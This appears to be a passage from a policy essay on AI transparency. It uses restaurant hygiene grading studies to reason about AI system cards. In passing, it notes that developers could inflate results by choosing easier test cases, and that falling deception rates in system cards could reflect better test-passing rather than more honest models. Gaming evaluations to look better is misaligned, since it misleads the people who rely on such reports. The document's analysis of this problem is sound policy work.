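*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* recommends writing disclosures for intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to consumers. Writing for intermediaries weakens the objection that few people will read a system card, because the public doesn't have to read it if journalists can compare it accurately with others.

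### Restaurant hygiene grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began to issue restaurants with grade cards based on its hygiene inspections. Restaurants in areas that had adopted the rule had to display them in their windows. The county had inspected restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the results in a standard form. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found three effects:

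- Inspection scores rose by about 5%.
- Restaurants' revenue became sensitive to hygiene, with an A bringing in about 5% more than a B.
- Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

The fall in illness made the grades a famous example of successful disclosure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that officials and commentators had cited this fall in 61% of the debates they identified over adopting such grades. But the finding didn't hold up when they examined data from 1983 to 2009 instead of 1995 to 1999.

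Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak before the grades came in, and illness was already falling as it ended. When Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader applied the original method to nearby counties that hadn't introduced grades, they found almost the same "effect". The method also assumed that foodborne illness and other digestive illness followed the same trend in the comparison area, although one was falling and the other rising. With Southern California as the comparison, the original model implied a fall of about 24% in Los Angeles. Without the assumption of a shared trend, the estimate was close to zero.

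Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply with the same title. They found a pronounced fall in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but not relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak explains the same pattern even if the grades had no effect.

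Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but the weaker evidence on illness makes the higher scores harder to interpret. Jin and Leslie had recognised that inspectors might have become more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business, and they used the fall in illness to argue that hygiene had really improved. Grades can lose their meaning, as in San Diego, where nearly every restaurant gets an A.

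The studies that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader review also found mixed results for other kinds of report card. Nursing home ratings led patients to choose better homes, but the effect was minimal. Report cards on heart surgery did more harm than good because they influenced which patients hospitals chose to treat. An AI developer could similarly improve its figures by choosing easier test cases.

The way officials present information also affects how customers respond to it. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with Yelp in San Francisco. Posting hygiene scores reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. An alert shown only for restaurants with poor conditions reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to get a second. For AI, this is a reason to flag clear outliers instead of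 ranking every model, especially when most differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The comparison with restaurants has limits. In Los Angeles, the county inspected and graded every restaurant, whereas AI developers mostly test their own models. Diners had one simple decision to make and could usually find another restaurant nearby. A company that has built its software around one AI model can't switch so easily, and it may care about several behaviours at once.

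Encouragingly, hygiene improved almost as much where displaying the card was voluntary as where it was compulsory. Customers may have been suspicious of restaurants that didn't display a card, since they knew that inspectors issued one to every restaurant. Readers of system cards don't have the same grounds for suspicion when a result is missing, because they can't tell whether the company has run the test. But Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants under voluntary display may have improved because they expected it to become compulsory.

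New York City also budgeted $3.2 million for grading, which raised its spending on food safety by about 19%. Regulators could justify a similar effort for AI more easily if they could show that better scores went with fewer real incidents. For that, they would need a record of incidents separate from test results, like the hospital admissions that Los Angeles could compare with its inspection scores. Without one, they couldn't tell whether a falling rate of deception in system cards meant that models had become more honest or only that developers had become better at passing the test.
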